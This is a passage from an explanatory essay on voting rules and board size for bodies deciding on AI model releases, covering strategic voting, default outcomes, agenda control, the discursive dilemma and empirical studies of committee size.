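The calculations so far assume that directors vote for what they believe. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that under a unanimity rule, rational jurors would sometimes vote against their own view, even if all of them wanted the correct verdict. A juror's vote matters only if it changes the outcome. Under unanimity, a vote to acquit does so only when all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror who leans towards acquittal can therefore reason that, whenever this vote matters, everyone else has seen signs of guilt and is probably right, and so vote to convict.

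If everyone always reasoned this way, the votes to convict would carry no information and the argument would collapse. The jurors reach an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy, when those who lean towards acquittal vote to convict only some of the time. For a board, let *s* be the probability that a director who judges an action wrong votes for it anyway. When *s* is between 0 and 1, it satisfies

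$$\left(\frac{p+(1-p)s}{(1-p)+ps}\right)^{n-1} = R\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The left side is how strong the evidence is when a director learns that all the others voted in favour. The right side is how strong that evidence must be to outweigh the director's own judgment and the extra harm of wrongly going ahead.

For five directors with *p* = 0.75, even prior odds and equal costs, *s* is 57%. Under unanimity, the wrong-go rate is then 14.4% rather than 0.1%, and the wrong-stop rate is 43.3%. A simple majority does better on both, with a rate of 10.4% for each error. As the board grows, the wrong-go rate rises towards 19.2% under unanimity but falls towards zero under a simple majority.

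The incentive to vote this way weakens as *R* rises and disappears at *R* = 27, where unanimity becomes the best quota. At *R* = 10, *s* is 11% and the wrong-go rate is 0.4%. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) proved more generally that when a group's members want the same thing but differ in ability, honest voting is rational only if no other quota would produce better decisions when everyone votes honestly. Even with the best quota, honesty may not be rational for everyone. A board that sets its quota too high may lose some of the caution it wanted, because directors start to rely on one another's vetoes.

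Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds two features of real trials to the model. First, many courts require a unanimous jury to acquit as well as to convict, and a divided jury leads to a mistrial and perhaps a new trial. A juror's vote can then be decisive when all the others favour acquittal as well as when they all favour conviction, so a juror can no longer infer from being decisive that the others favour conviction. Second, jurors can talk before they vote. Coughlan identified conditions under which each feature makes honest voting an equilibrium, and showed that unanimity then outperforms every other rule.

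A board could treat every divided vote like a mistrial and vote again later. If the five directors voted honestly, with new, independent evidence each round, until they unanimously agreed to act or not to act, each error rate would be 0.4%. They would need about four rounds on average. Reconsidering the same evidence would help much less. Delay also amounts to a temporary decision, because the model is either on or off the market in the meantime.

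Experiments support parts of both arguments. Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (2000) had groups of three or six vote on which of two jars was in front of them. Each participant privately drew a ball whose colour indicated the right jar 70% of the time. When a unanimous vote was needed to "convict" and participants could not confer, those whose ball indicated "innocence" voted to "convict" 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The theory predicted 31% and 65%.

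Many people did vote strategically, but those in larger groups did so less than predicted. A group of six could convict only if all six voted to, so it would convict an innocent defendant about 19% of the time at the predicted rate of strategic voting, but only about 7% at the observed rate. Contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction, the experiment produced fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. When the researchers added a straw poll, most participants reported their colour honestly.

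Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) let groups of nine exchange messages freely before voting by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Each member's private clue was again right 70% of the time, so nine honestly pooled clues would point to the right answer about 90% of the time. The three rules produced clearly different results when groups voted without discussion. Discussion shrank these differences and improved decisions under every rule, and participants usually shared their clues. Feddersen had earlier told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. The 2011 experiment is more encouraging, although its participants had simple clues to report and no careers at stake.

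The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests that people may not vote strategically because they care about voting honestly. In a large electorate, that motive can easily prevail because one vote almost never changes the result. This is less reassuring for a small board. With five independent directors and a simple majority, the other four split evenly 21% of the time, so a director has good reason to think about the case where their vote decides the result.

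The quota still matters after discussion, because directors who agree about the facts may accept different levels of risk. Suppose five directors all put the chance that a release would cause serious harm at 2%, but the highest chances they would accept are 10%, 5%, 4%, 1% and 0.1%. Three would approve the release, so it passes by simple majority but fails if it needs four votes. In effect, a simple majority applies the third-highest limit (4%), a quota of four applies the fourth-highest (1%), and unanimity applies the most cautious director's limit (0.1%).

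### What happens when a vote fails

A high quota prevents unsafe releases only if the default, meaning what happens when a vote fails, is not to release. Suppose the five independent directors must decide about an unsafe model, and any motion needs four votes. If the model is released only when a motion to release it passes, it is released 1.6% of the time. If the release goes ahead unless a motion to halt it passes, the model is released 36.7% of the time.

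A board can correct for this by adjusting the quota. Requiring four of five votes to approve a release has the same effect as letting any two directors halt it. In general, requiring *k* of *n* votes to approve a release is equivalent to requiring *n* − *k* + 1 votes to halt it. A board that wants strong protection against unsafe releases should therefore either require a vote to approve every release or set a low quota for stopping one.

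The board can also choose the default for some other decisions. For example, a pause can end on a fixed date unless the board renews it, or continue until the board lifts it. Each rule favors one side, so the board should choose between them before it knows which side will have the votes.

### The chief executive's casting vote

A board with an even number of directors present can tie. Suppose six directors each have a competence of 0.75 and judge independently, and a tied motion fails. The wrong-go rate is 3.8% and the wrong-stop rate is 16.9%. If the chief executive votes as a director and then decides any tie, both rates become 10.4%, the same as for a five-director board deciding by simple majority.

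This calculation treats the chief executive as an impartial judge. If the chief executive votes for every release, the wrong-go rate is 10.4% when ties fail and 36.7% when the chief executive has a casting vote, because a release then needs the support of only two of the other five directors. Anthropic's charter gave its chief executive a casting vote in October 2026, though the rule may not have remained in force after the share offering. A board can keep the casting vote for routine business but require a fixed number of votes for a release, such as four out of six, so that a three-to-three split blocks it.

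### Quorums, abstentions and other rules

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists the choices an AI company faces when it sets up a body to advise on or oversee ethical questions. Such a body is usually separate from the board of directors, but both involve most of the same choices. One of the paper's main examples is Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram.

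| Choice | Options | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | More than half, a larger share such as 67%, unanimity, or more votes than any other option | A majority of the members present |
| Voting rights | All members, some members, or outside experts on a particular issue | Only a subcommittee's members vote on its issues |
| Abstention | Always, never, or only for some decisions | Allowed except when deliberating on a case |
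| Proxy votes | Always, never, or in cases such as illness | Never |
| Meetings | Regular, when needed, or both | Once a year, with special meetings in emergencies |
| Notice | Any period | Eight weeks for meetings in person; normally two days for remote ones |
| Records | Various rules on what to record and who may see it | Members get minutes within a week |

Schuett and colleagues also discuss quorums and voting power. They expect most boards to give each member one vote, but mention quadratic voting, which lets members express how strongly they prefer an option. Log-odds weighting differs because it weights votes by members' accuracy, and a member may feel strongly about a question without being good at answering it.

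Whether a majority is counted from all members or only those present matters most when directors are absent. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six, but if seven attend, a majority of those present is four. On a board of five with a quorum of three, two directors can pass a motion. If each director independently judges correctly 75% of the time, three directors voting by majority will approve 15.6% of the proposals they should reject, compared with 10.4% for all five. A board can keep absences from lowering the threshold by requiring a fixed number of votes for its most serious decisions.

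When a motion needs a fixed number of votes, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Schuett and colleagues say that members with a conflict of interest must abstain, so if two of five directors have conflicts and a motion needs four votes, it can't pass. The charter could allow for temporary replacements or set a separate quota for such cases.

Schuett and colleagues warn that a board may be unable to adopt some decisions if the required majority or quorum is too high, which could bias it towards inaction. They also warn that a board may respond badly to an emergency if it can't call a meeting itself. A committee with the power to halt a release can't use that power if only the company can call its meetings.

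### When several organisations can act alone

A careful quota at one organisation may achieve little if others can take the same action. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose several well-meaning groups each estimate the value of an action, such as publishing a dangerous finding, and any group that thinks it is positive goes ahead. The group with the most optimistic estimate then decides for everyone, so the action happens more often than it should.

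For example, suppose the action's true value is −1 and each group's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. One group acting alone would publish by mistake 16% of the time. With five groups, at least one would publish 58% of the time. The mistake becomes more likely as the number of groups grows, even though none of them is reckless or less competent than the rest.

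Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed a principle of conformity, under which each group takes account of the others before acting. The groups could share their evidence and reason together. Each could require a more favourable estimate before acting than it would if it were alone, since its decision to publish makes a difference only if all the others have held back. Or they could agree to follow a joint procedure, such as a majority vote. Conformity can do harm when the groups share an error, because it may restrain the one group that has noticed the mistake. The same mechanism can also stop good projects when each of five groups has a veto, because the most pessimistic group then decides whether a project goes ahead.

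The curse also affects how AI laboratories should set their quotas. Suppose five laboratories have equally dangerous models, each has a five-member board like the independent one above, and the boards err independently of one another. The chance that at least one laboratory releases its model is 42% if every board decides by simple majority, and 7.6% if every board requires four votes. When one release anywhere would do most of the damage, a board that considers only its own error rate will therefore set its quota too low. But if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, holding back prevents less harm, so the case for the higher quota is weaker.

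## Choosing among several options, and voting on reasons

A board deciding about a new model usually has more than two options. It could release the model to everyone, release it only to vetted customers, delay while staff run more tests, or cancel it. With three or more options, the result can depend on the order of the votes, the voting rule and the list of options, even if no director changes their mind. Whoever controls these details, often the chair or management, has some power over the outcome.

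### Majority cycles and agenda control

Suppose three directors rank three options like this:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full release | Limited release | Delay |
| 2 | Limited release | Delay | Full release |
| 3 | Delay | Full release | Limited release |

Director 3 wants more tests, but thinks that if the model is released at all, everyone who has to defend against it should have it too.

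Directors 1 and 3 prefer full release to limited release, Directors 1 and 2 prefer limited release to delay, and Directors 2 and 3 prefer delay to full release. Whichever option the board chooses, two of its three directors prefer the same alternative. Condorcet described such cycles in the same book as his jury theorem.

If the chair puts the options to the vote in pairs and drops each loser, the option that enters last wins. A chair who wants a limited release can start with full release against delay. Delay wins that vote and then loses to limited release. Starting with limited release against delay leads to full release, and starting with full release against limited release leads to delay.

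The chair can even obtain a result that every director thinks is worse than another available option, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* shows. The board might also have a fourth option, a limited release with weaker monitoring, which each director ranks just below the ordinary limited release. The chair first holds a vote between full release and the ordinary limited release, and full release wins. Full release then loses to delay, and delay loses to the weakly monitored release.

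Cycles are probably uncommon on small boards. If every ranking were equally likely, five directors would produce a cycle among three options about 7% of the time. With four options, about 14% of the time no option would beat all the others. Real rankings are not random, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer.

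The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that cycles can't occur if the options lie on a line and each director likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. With an odd number of directors, the middle director's favourite then beats every other option. Cancellation, delay, limited release and full release form such a line if directors differ only in how cautious they are. Director 3's ranking doesn't fit the line because it also depends on who gets access. A chair who finds a cycle should look for a second consideration like access. But the absence of a cycle doesn't show good judgment, since directors who all follow one source will rank the options alike.

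### What May and Arrow proved

When there are only two options, Kenneth May's theorem of 1952 gives a strong argument for a simple majority. May proved that it is the only rule that works for every combination of votes, counts all voters equally, treats both options alike, and never hurts an option for gaining votes, while letting one extra vote break a tie. A board may have good reason to treat the options differently. Requiring four votes out of five to release a model favours withholding it, much as the presumption of innocence favours acquittal. Giving the chief executive a casting vote is harder to defend, because it counts voters unequally.

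Kenneth Arrow showed that no rule does as well with three or more options. He looked for a way to combine members' rankings into a group ranking that would meet five conditions:

- It accepts any rankings that the members submit.
- The group ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two.
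- No member always gets their way.

No voting rule meets all five conditions. The first and fourth matter most for a board. If the directors' rankings fit Black's line, pairwise majority voting meets the other four. If they don't, the board's ranking of any two options may have to depend on which others are on the list, which gives people a reason to manipulate the list. Arrow's theorem assumes that members supply only rankings, but directors can also say how likely they think serious harm is and how much risk they would accept. This information can help when rankings alone give no clear answer.

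A board usually needs only a winner, not a complete ranking, but the difficulty remains. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting rule that accepts all possible rankings, always picks a single winner, and has at least three options that can win must either make one voter a dictator or sometimes reward a voter for submitting a false ranking. Directors who have discussed a release for hours probably know enough about one another to take advantage of this, though few voters in a large election do.

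### Four voting rules on one board

Suppose a board of seven has these rankings:

| Directors | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | Full release, limited release, delay, cancel |
| 1 | Limited release, delay, cancel, full release |
| 2 | Delay, cancel, limited release, full release |
| 1 | Cancel, delay, limited release, full release |

Under plurality, each director votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins. The Borda count gives an option three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. Under pairwise comparison, an option wins if it beats each of the others by majority. Under approval voting, directors vote for as many options as they like. For the approval row, suppose the director who prefers limited release approves only that option and each of the others approves their top two.

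| Rule | Full | Limited | Delay | Cancel | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (votes) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Full release |
| Borda count (points) | 9 | 12 | 13 | 8 | Delay |
| Pairwise comparison (wins) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Limited release |
| Approval voting (approvals) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Limited release |

Plurality voting does worst here. Full release wins even though four of the seven directors rank it last and it would lose a head-to-head vote against every other option, four to three. It wins because those four directors split their votes among three more cautious options. Someone who wants full release can therefore help it win by proposing several cautious options.

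The Borda count uses more of each ranking, but options that have no chance of winning can change the result. Delay wins when all four options are on the list. If the board removes cancellation and gives two points for first place and one for second, limited release beats delay by 8 points to 7. A director who wants a delay could therefore get it by proposing cancellation. Directors can also change the result by ranking options falsely. With all four options on the list, any one of the three directors who want a full release could change the result from delay to limited release by ranking limited release first and delay last.

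The result of approval voting depends on how many options each director approves. If the three who want a full release approve only that, and the director who prefers limited release also approves delay, delay wins. With the same rankings, full release or cancellation could win if directors approved more or fewer options. The board could define approval, but it would need to choose the definition carefully. If directors approve every option they consider safe enough, nearly all of them will approve cancellation.

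Pairwise comparison is the best choice for most boards, although theorists still disagree about it. The mathematician Donald Saari argues for the Borda count because he thinks voters whose rankings form a perfect cycle should cancel out, which they may not do under pairwise comparison. Suppose three directors all rank delay last and prefer limited to full release by two to one, so limited release wins. If six more directors join, two with each of the rankings in the three-director example above, full release beats both alternatives by five votes to four, even though the six newcomers seem evenly balanced.

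A board that adopts pairwise comparison can hold a single ballot. Each director writes down a ranking and the secretary works out the comparisons, so no one can steer the result by setting the order of votes. The board should decide in advance how to resolve a cycle. It could use the Borda count, as Black proposed, or take the most cautious option in the cycle. The winner should still have to meet the board's quota for a release. In the example, limited release beats delay by only four votes to three, so if a release needs five votes, the model stays unreleased.

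Directors should be able to add options before the ballot, because no voting rule can choose an option that isn't on the list. If management drafts the list, its omissions limit every director's choices. Adding options carries little risk under pairwise comparison, because a new option can't change the result unless it beats the current winner.

### The discursive dilemma

Directors can vote the same way for reasons that contradict each other. One might support a release because the model seems too weak to do harm, and another because the safeguards seem strong enough to contain a powerful model. At least one of them is wrong about the model, but the board would not learn this from a vote on the release alone.

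A board could vote on the reasons instead. If a release requires both trustworthy evaluations and safeguards that hold, members would vote separately on whether each condition is met.

| Director | Can the board trust the evaluations? | Do the safeguards hold? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for a release and a majority rejects the release. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986, using the example of a court that must decide whether a defendant had a contractual duty and whether the defendant broke it. The philosopher Philip Pettit later called the general problem the *discursive dilemma*.

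Christian List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002) that other voting methods share this weakness. No method can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts any consistent set of individual judgments, treats members equally, and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. A high quota can prevent the inconsistency, but it leaves some questions open. If a board of five accepts a statement only with four votes, it can't accept both conditions and also accept that it should not release, because at least one director would have had to vote for all three, which would be inconsistent.

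*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) says it is unclear whether the problem matters much in practice. A simple model suggests it could matter for a board. If both conditions hold and five directors each have a 75% chance of judging each condition correctly, with all ten judgments independent, the dilemma arises 18.8% of the time.

### Which vote finds the truth more often

Voting on the conditions and voting directly on the release lead to different errors. This table uses the same five directors.

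| | Majority on each condition | Four votes on each condition | Majority on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong stop, when both conditions hold | 19.6% | 60.0% | 38.4% |
| Wrong go, when one condition fails | 9.3% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Wrong go, when both fail | 1.1% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |

A direct vote is more cautious because a director supports the release only after accepting both conditions. When both conditions hold, a director who judges each correctly 75% of the time will accept both only 56% of the time. If the director were right 70% of the time on each, that figure would be 49%. Because this is below half, enlarging the board would make a direct vote less likely to approve a sound release.

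Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, found the same pattern for a committee of eleven with a competence (*p*) of 0.75. Voting on the conditions approved 93.3% of sound cases, compared with 66.5% for a direct vote. It also wrongly approved 3.3% of cases in which exactly one condition failed, compared with 0.8% for a direct vote. They proved that voting on the conditions is better whenever wrongly approving a case is no worse than wrongly rejecting one. For a committee of three, the direct vote becomes better once wrongly approving is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times as bad as wrongly rejecting, which is 3 times when *p* is 0.75.

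If half the models are sound and half fail exactly one condition, the direct vote does better for the board of five than a simple majority on each condition once a wrong go is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a wrong stop. But if a wrong go is between about 5.5 and 27 times as bad, requiring four votes on each condition does better than a direct vote with any quota.

A board may also care whether it was right for the right reasons. Bovens and Rabinowicz proved in *Democracy and Argument* that voting on the conditions always makes this more likely than a direct vote does. If most directors judge both conditions correctly, a majority is right on each condition, but a majority can also be right on each when no majority is right about both. The board of five has an 80.4% chance of being right for the right reasons if it votes on the conditions, and a 61.6% chance if it votes directly.

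Bovens and Rabinowicz found that when only the final answer counts, voting on the conditions is still usually more accurate, but a direct vote can be right more often when the board is small, its members are less competent and the conditions seldom hold. Suppose that each of two conditions holds independently in 20% of cases and that each member judges a condition correctly 60% of the time. A board of five is then right 92.0% of the time with a direct vote and 84.5% of the time if it votes on the conditions. This is weak support for the direct vote, because a board that refused every release would be right 96% of the time.

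Neither method protects a board against a shared error about one condition. Suppose the safeguards fail, but a misleading summary convinces all five directors that they hold. Each director's view of the release then depends only on whether they trust the evaluations. If the evaluations are sound, the board approves the release 89.6% of the time under either method. Voting on the conditions at least records that every director relied on the claim about the safeguards, so the board knows which claim needs checking. An error about the evaluations can also lead to an error about the safeguards, since directors may use those evaluations to judge the safeguards.

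### How directors can manipulate a vote on reasons

Director 2 in the three-director example trusts the evaluations but opposes the release. If the board votes on the conditions, Director 2 can block the release by claiming not to trust the evaluations. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that a direct vote on the release prevents this tactic. However, it lets directors act on motives they never have to state, such as a wish to please investors.

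The order of the votes matters again if the board treats each decision as binding on the next. If it votes on the evaluations and then on the safeguards, it commits itself to a release. If it votes on the evaluations and then on the release, it refuses the release and must conclude that the safeguards fail.

The wording of the conditions can also decide the result. Suppose one director trusts only the model's filter to stop misuse, a second trusts only the monitoring of users, and a third trusts neither. If the board votes on each safeguard separately, it rejects both by two votes to one. If it votes on whether at least one of them works, it votes yes by two to one.

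### When to use each vote

Voting on the conditions works best when directors agree in advance on what a release requires and can phrase each requirement as a question of fact. Management also learns from the votes what to fix. If directors disagree about the requirements themselves, for example because some would accept weaker safeguards in exchange for earlier medical benefits, they should vote directly on the release, because otherwise whoever wrote the list of conditions would settle a disagreement about values for them.

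For a major release, the board could fix the wording and the quota for each condition before the test results arrive. It could also ask directors to give reasons for each answer, which makes a false answer harder to defend, and take a straw poll on the release itself. If both conditions pass but most directors oppose the release, only a minority thinks both conditions are met, and the board should seek new evidence on the condition that divides directors most.

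## How large the board should be

The voting rules above treat the number of directors as fixed, usually at five. A board can also choose its size, and a larger board has benefits and drawbacks that the voting formulas leave out.

### What changes as a board grows

A larger board is more likely to include someone who knows about a given problem. If each director has an independent 20% chance of knowing about a flaw in a safety test, the chance that at least one knows is 49% on a board of three, 67% on a board of five and 87% on a board of nine. Individual mistakes also cancel out more fully in a larger group, except for those the directors share. Each new director adds less to both benefits than the one before.

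Each director gets less time to speak on a larger board. If an hour is split equally, five directors get twelve minutes each, while twelve get only five. Directors may also be less willing to admit confusion in front of eleven colleagues than four. Urgent meetings take longer to arrange. Secrets are harder to keep, which matters most when the board is considering whether to remove a chief executive. If each director has an independent 2% chance of leaking the plan, the chance of a leak is 9.6% on a board of five and 21.5% on a board of twelve.

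Working in a group can also reduce effort. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, 47 teams of 1 to 32 people worked online on a realistic crisis-mapping task, and people in teams put in less effort than people working alone.

### When directors leave the reading to others

Koriyama and Szentes (2009), in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, worked out how this loss of effort affects the best committee size. In their model, all the members want the same decision. Each first decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to put in effort *c* to get a piece of evidence. For a director, that might mean a weekend reading evaluation reports. The members then pool their evidence and make the best decision it supports, so a member can let the others down only by arriving unprepared.

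A member weighs the cost against how much one more piece of evidence would improve the decision. Let *g*(*n*) be the value to that member of adding a piece when the committee already has *n*. This value falls as *n* rises. On a committee of *k*, everyone prepares only if

$$c < g(k-1)$$

because each member expects the other *k* − 1 to bring evidence. Call the largest committee that passes this test *K*. Up to *K*, everyone prepares and a larger committee does better. Beyond *K*, some members prepare only some of the time or not at all. Koriyama and Szentes proved that the best size is either *K* or *K* + 1.

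In the paper's numerical example, a single piece of evidence points to the right answer 84% of the time, and the burden of preparing is about 1/4,200 of a member's average loss from a wrong decision. *K* is then 11, and the best board size is 12. If the burden is ten times as large, *K* falls to 7, and if it is a hundred times as large, *K* falls to 3.

In the case where preparing is most burdensome, a board of seven has several equilibria. In one, three directors always prepare and four never do, so the board is wrong 4.2% of the time, as often as a board of three. In another, each director prepares about 55% of the time and the board is wrong 3.6% of the time. If all seven prepared, it would be wrong 0.4% of the time.

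The extra directors therefore add little, but they do little harm. Koriyama and Szentes proved that even in its worst equilibrium, a committee that is too large does better than one that is two members below the best size. If the best size is 12, a committee of 50 does better than a committee of 10. The proof requires the value of extra evidence to fall quickly. This holds when the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve, but not when each member's evidence is only a yes or no. The proof also assumes that members pool their evidence perfectly at any size. A real board of 50 would struggle to hold a discussion, so the theorem shows only that idle members are a minor problem.

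In the model, members prepare too little because each counts only their own benefit from a better decision, and nobody can see who has done the work. This suggests that a chair can get directors to prepare more by giving each a different report to read and present. Assigning reports matters more when the quota is high. Koriyama and Szentes cite a result by Nicola Persico that a rule requiring strong consensus is best only when members' evidence is accurate. Otherwise, each member is so unlikely to change the outcome that preparing isn't worth the effort.

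### When a smaller group is more accurate

Even if everyone prepares, a larger group can be less accurate. Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, modelled animals that choose between two options by majority, using two cues. One cue looks the same to every animal, while each animal samples the other independently. Each animal separately follows one cue or the other, whereas in the shared-source model either all the members follow the common source or none do.

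Suppose that each director follows management's paper half the time and otherwise judges independently, and that the paper and the directors' own judgments are each right 70% of the time. The first column of the table gives the board's accuracy.

| Directors | Half the votes follow one paper | One question in five misleads most people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 74.2% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 75.2% | 85.7% |
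| 7 | 75.1% | 85.6% |
| 9 | 74.8% | 85.3% |
| No limit | 70.0% | 80.0% |

When the paper is wrong, the half of the board who follow it vote the wrong way, and so do three in ten of the rest. On a very large board, that adds up to about 65% of the vote, so the result matches the paper every time. On a small board, chance sometimes produces a majority who ignored the paper and got the answer right. Large groups avoid this problem only if more than half their members can be expected to reach the right answer on their own. The same limit applies to copying an opinion leader.

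Kao and Couzin found that very large groups approached certainty in only 31% of the combinations of cue reliability and behaviour they considered. This figure is a share of possible parameter values, so a board can't use it to estimate how often it will face such a decision.

Unusually hard questions have a similar effect. In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos used simulations and mathematics to show that moderate-sized groups often have the best average accuracy across a range of easy and hard tasks. The second column of the table shows why, assuming that each director is right 90% of the time on four questions out of five, but only 40% of the time on the fifth. A board of five already gets more than 99% of the easier questions right, so adding members barely helps with those, but it keeps making the majority less accurate on the hard ones. The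 Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic is a professor, puts the best size for choices such as a medical diagnosis at around five to seven randomly selected people.

In both columns, boards of three to nine directors differ by only about one percentage point. Under these models, a board has good reason to avoid becoming very large, but hardly any reason to prefer five directors to seven.

### Experiments with interest-rate committees

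The closest experimental evidence on size comes from simulated central banks. Alan Blinder, who had sat on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, and John Morgan asked students to manage a simple computer economy. In each game, players set interest rates over 20 quarters and tried to keep unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2%. At a random point in the first ten quarters, a lasting shock hit the economy, and players had to detect it among smaller random disturbances. They lost points for missing either target and each time they changed the rate.

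In Blinder and Morgan's first experiment, at Princeton, groups of five averaged 88.3 out of 100 and individuals 85.3. Their second, reported in *Leadership in Groups* (2008), had 252 Berkeley students play alone, then in groups of four or eight, then alone again. Groups averaged 86.6 and individuals 81.1. Groups of eight scored 2.3 points more than groups of four, but the difference fell to 1.3 points after the researchers allowed for members' average ability, and to 1.0 after they also allowed for the best member's ability. The last difference was not statistically significant. Larger groups needed no more data than smaller ones before they first changed the interest rate, though the experiment did not measure how long they talked.

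Blinder and Morgan attribute the small advantage of groups of eight partly to patience, because these groups changed the interest rate 0.27 fewer times per game. Each change lowered a game's score by half a point, so avoiding those deductions accounts for only about 0.14 points of the 1.3-point advantage. The rest must come from steering the economy better or from chance. Ability mattered far more than size. Group size alone explained 3% of the variation in group scores, while size and average ability together explained 24%.

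The researchers suggest that the best size might be six, midway between four and eight, or that four and eight are too close together to differ much. They also point out that everyone in their groups did the same job with the same figures. Members of a real committee can specialise, so the benefit of each extra member may shrink more slowly. An AI laboratory's board might gain more from adding a security specialist and a biologist than these student groups did from adding members.

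Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, ran a similar experiment for the Bank of England with 170 students at the London School of Economics, in 34 committees of five. The computer set the rate at the middle of the five votes. Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41, but the individual average includes the first few games, when players were still learning. Individuals averaged 51 in their last four games, which is a fairer comparison.

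Part of the gain came from the voting rule, since taking the middle vote removes the effect of one or two very bad players. Lombardelli and colleagues think members also learned from seeing one another's votes. Committees that could talk did no better than those that could not, scoring 67 against 69, an insignificant difference. All the committees had five members, and the researchers say their results have no bearing on how large a committee should be.

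These players also got a score every quarter and could correct their mistakes in the next one, but an AI board seldom has that chance. The experiments are therefore good evidence that several people outperform one at a task they can practise, but weaker evidence that they do so on a decision they will make only once.

### Studies of company boards

Yermack (1996), in *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors*, studied 452 large US industrial corporations using data from 1984 to 1991. Companies with smaller boards had a higher Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. The association remained after Yermack controlled for company size, industry, growth opportunities and other features.

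*Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2008) found that complex companies, which need more advice, have larger boards with more outside directors. It also reports that Tobin's Q rises with board size in complex companies and falls with it in simple ones, and that the number of outside directors drives this relation. An AI laboratory looks like a complex company, but these findings offer only tentative support for giving it a large board, because complexity is hard to measure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (2025) notes that earlier studies relied on crude measures, such as a company's size or its number of business segments, which may reflect something other than complexity.

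Neither Yermack's study nor the one by Coles and colleagues shows that board size affects a company's performance, because companies choose the size of their own boards. A company in trouble may add directors to help it recover, and researchers would then find large boards at weak companies even if the new directors were helping.

German law provides a better test. Large German companies have a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. A 1976 law requires this board to have at least 12 members if the company has between 2,000 and 10,000 employees in Germany, and at least 16 if it has between 10,000 and 20,000. A company with 10,100 employees is much like one with 9,900, so a sudden difference in performance at the threshold probably comes from the larger board.

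Jenter, Schmid and Urban (2023), in *Does Board Size Matter?*, compared 67 companies on either side of the employee threshold between 1987 and 2016. Boards had at least 16 directors at 40% of the companies below the threshold and 89% of those above it. Return on assets (annual profit before interest and tax as a share of total assets) dropped by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points at the threshold, and Tobin's Q by about 0.2 from an average of 1.35. The researchers found no significant drop in return on assets when they repeated the test at eight other employee numbers, where the law requires no change.

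Companies might have avoided the larger board by staying just under 10,000 employees. Jenter and colleagues found no sign of this but could not rule it out, so they also looked at the law's introduction, when companies had little time to adjust their workforce. They matched 38 companies that had more than 10,000 employees in 1975 with 38 smaller ones. Return on assets fell by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points more at the larger companies from before the law to after it.

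The researchers could not establish why larger boards did worse. The damage did not fade as new directors settled in, and the researchers found no evidence that larger boards dismissed fewer chief executives or paid executives more. But larger boards did seem to approve worse acquisitions. When a company just above the threshold announced one, its share price did 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points worse over five days than that of a company just below. Acquisitions are the closest thing the study measured to an AI board's problem, because they are large decisions that are hard to undo.

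This is the best evidence that board size itself affects real organisations, but the samples are small, and employees' representatives hold half the seats on all these boards. The comparison is also between boards of 12 and 16 directors, so it gives a laboratory with seven directors a reason not to grow to 16 but doesn't show whether it should grow to nine.

### Choosing a number

Five to nine voting directors is a defensible range. Below five, a single absence or mistake has a large effect. Above nine, the theoretical gains are small, discussion gets harder, and the German results suggest that a board can eventually become harmfully large. The evidence doesn't favor any one size within the range. Custom lends the range weak support, since Galesic (2017) lists 5 to 12 members as typical of central bank boards. Anthropic's seven seats and the OpenAI Foundation's eight directors are both within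 the range, but a safety nonprofit with three directors should consider adding two.

A larger board can keep all its members and refer its hardest decisions to a committee of five or seven. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, a follow-up to Kao and Couzin's work on animals, found that subgroups can make a large group decide as if it were much smaller.

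#### Odd and even numbers

Central banks' interest-rate committees have an odd number of members far more often than an even number, according to a survey that Blinder and Morgan cite. If directors can only vote yes or no, both answers are equally likely to be right beforehand, and both errors are equally harmful, a board of four is no more accurate than a board of three, because the fourth vote can create a tie but can't overturn a majority.

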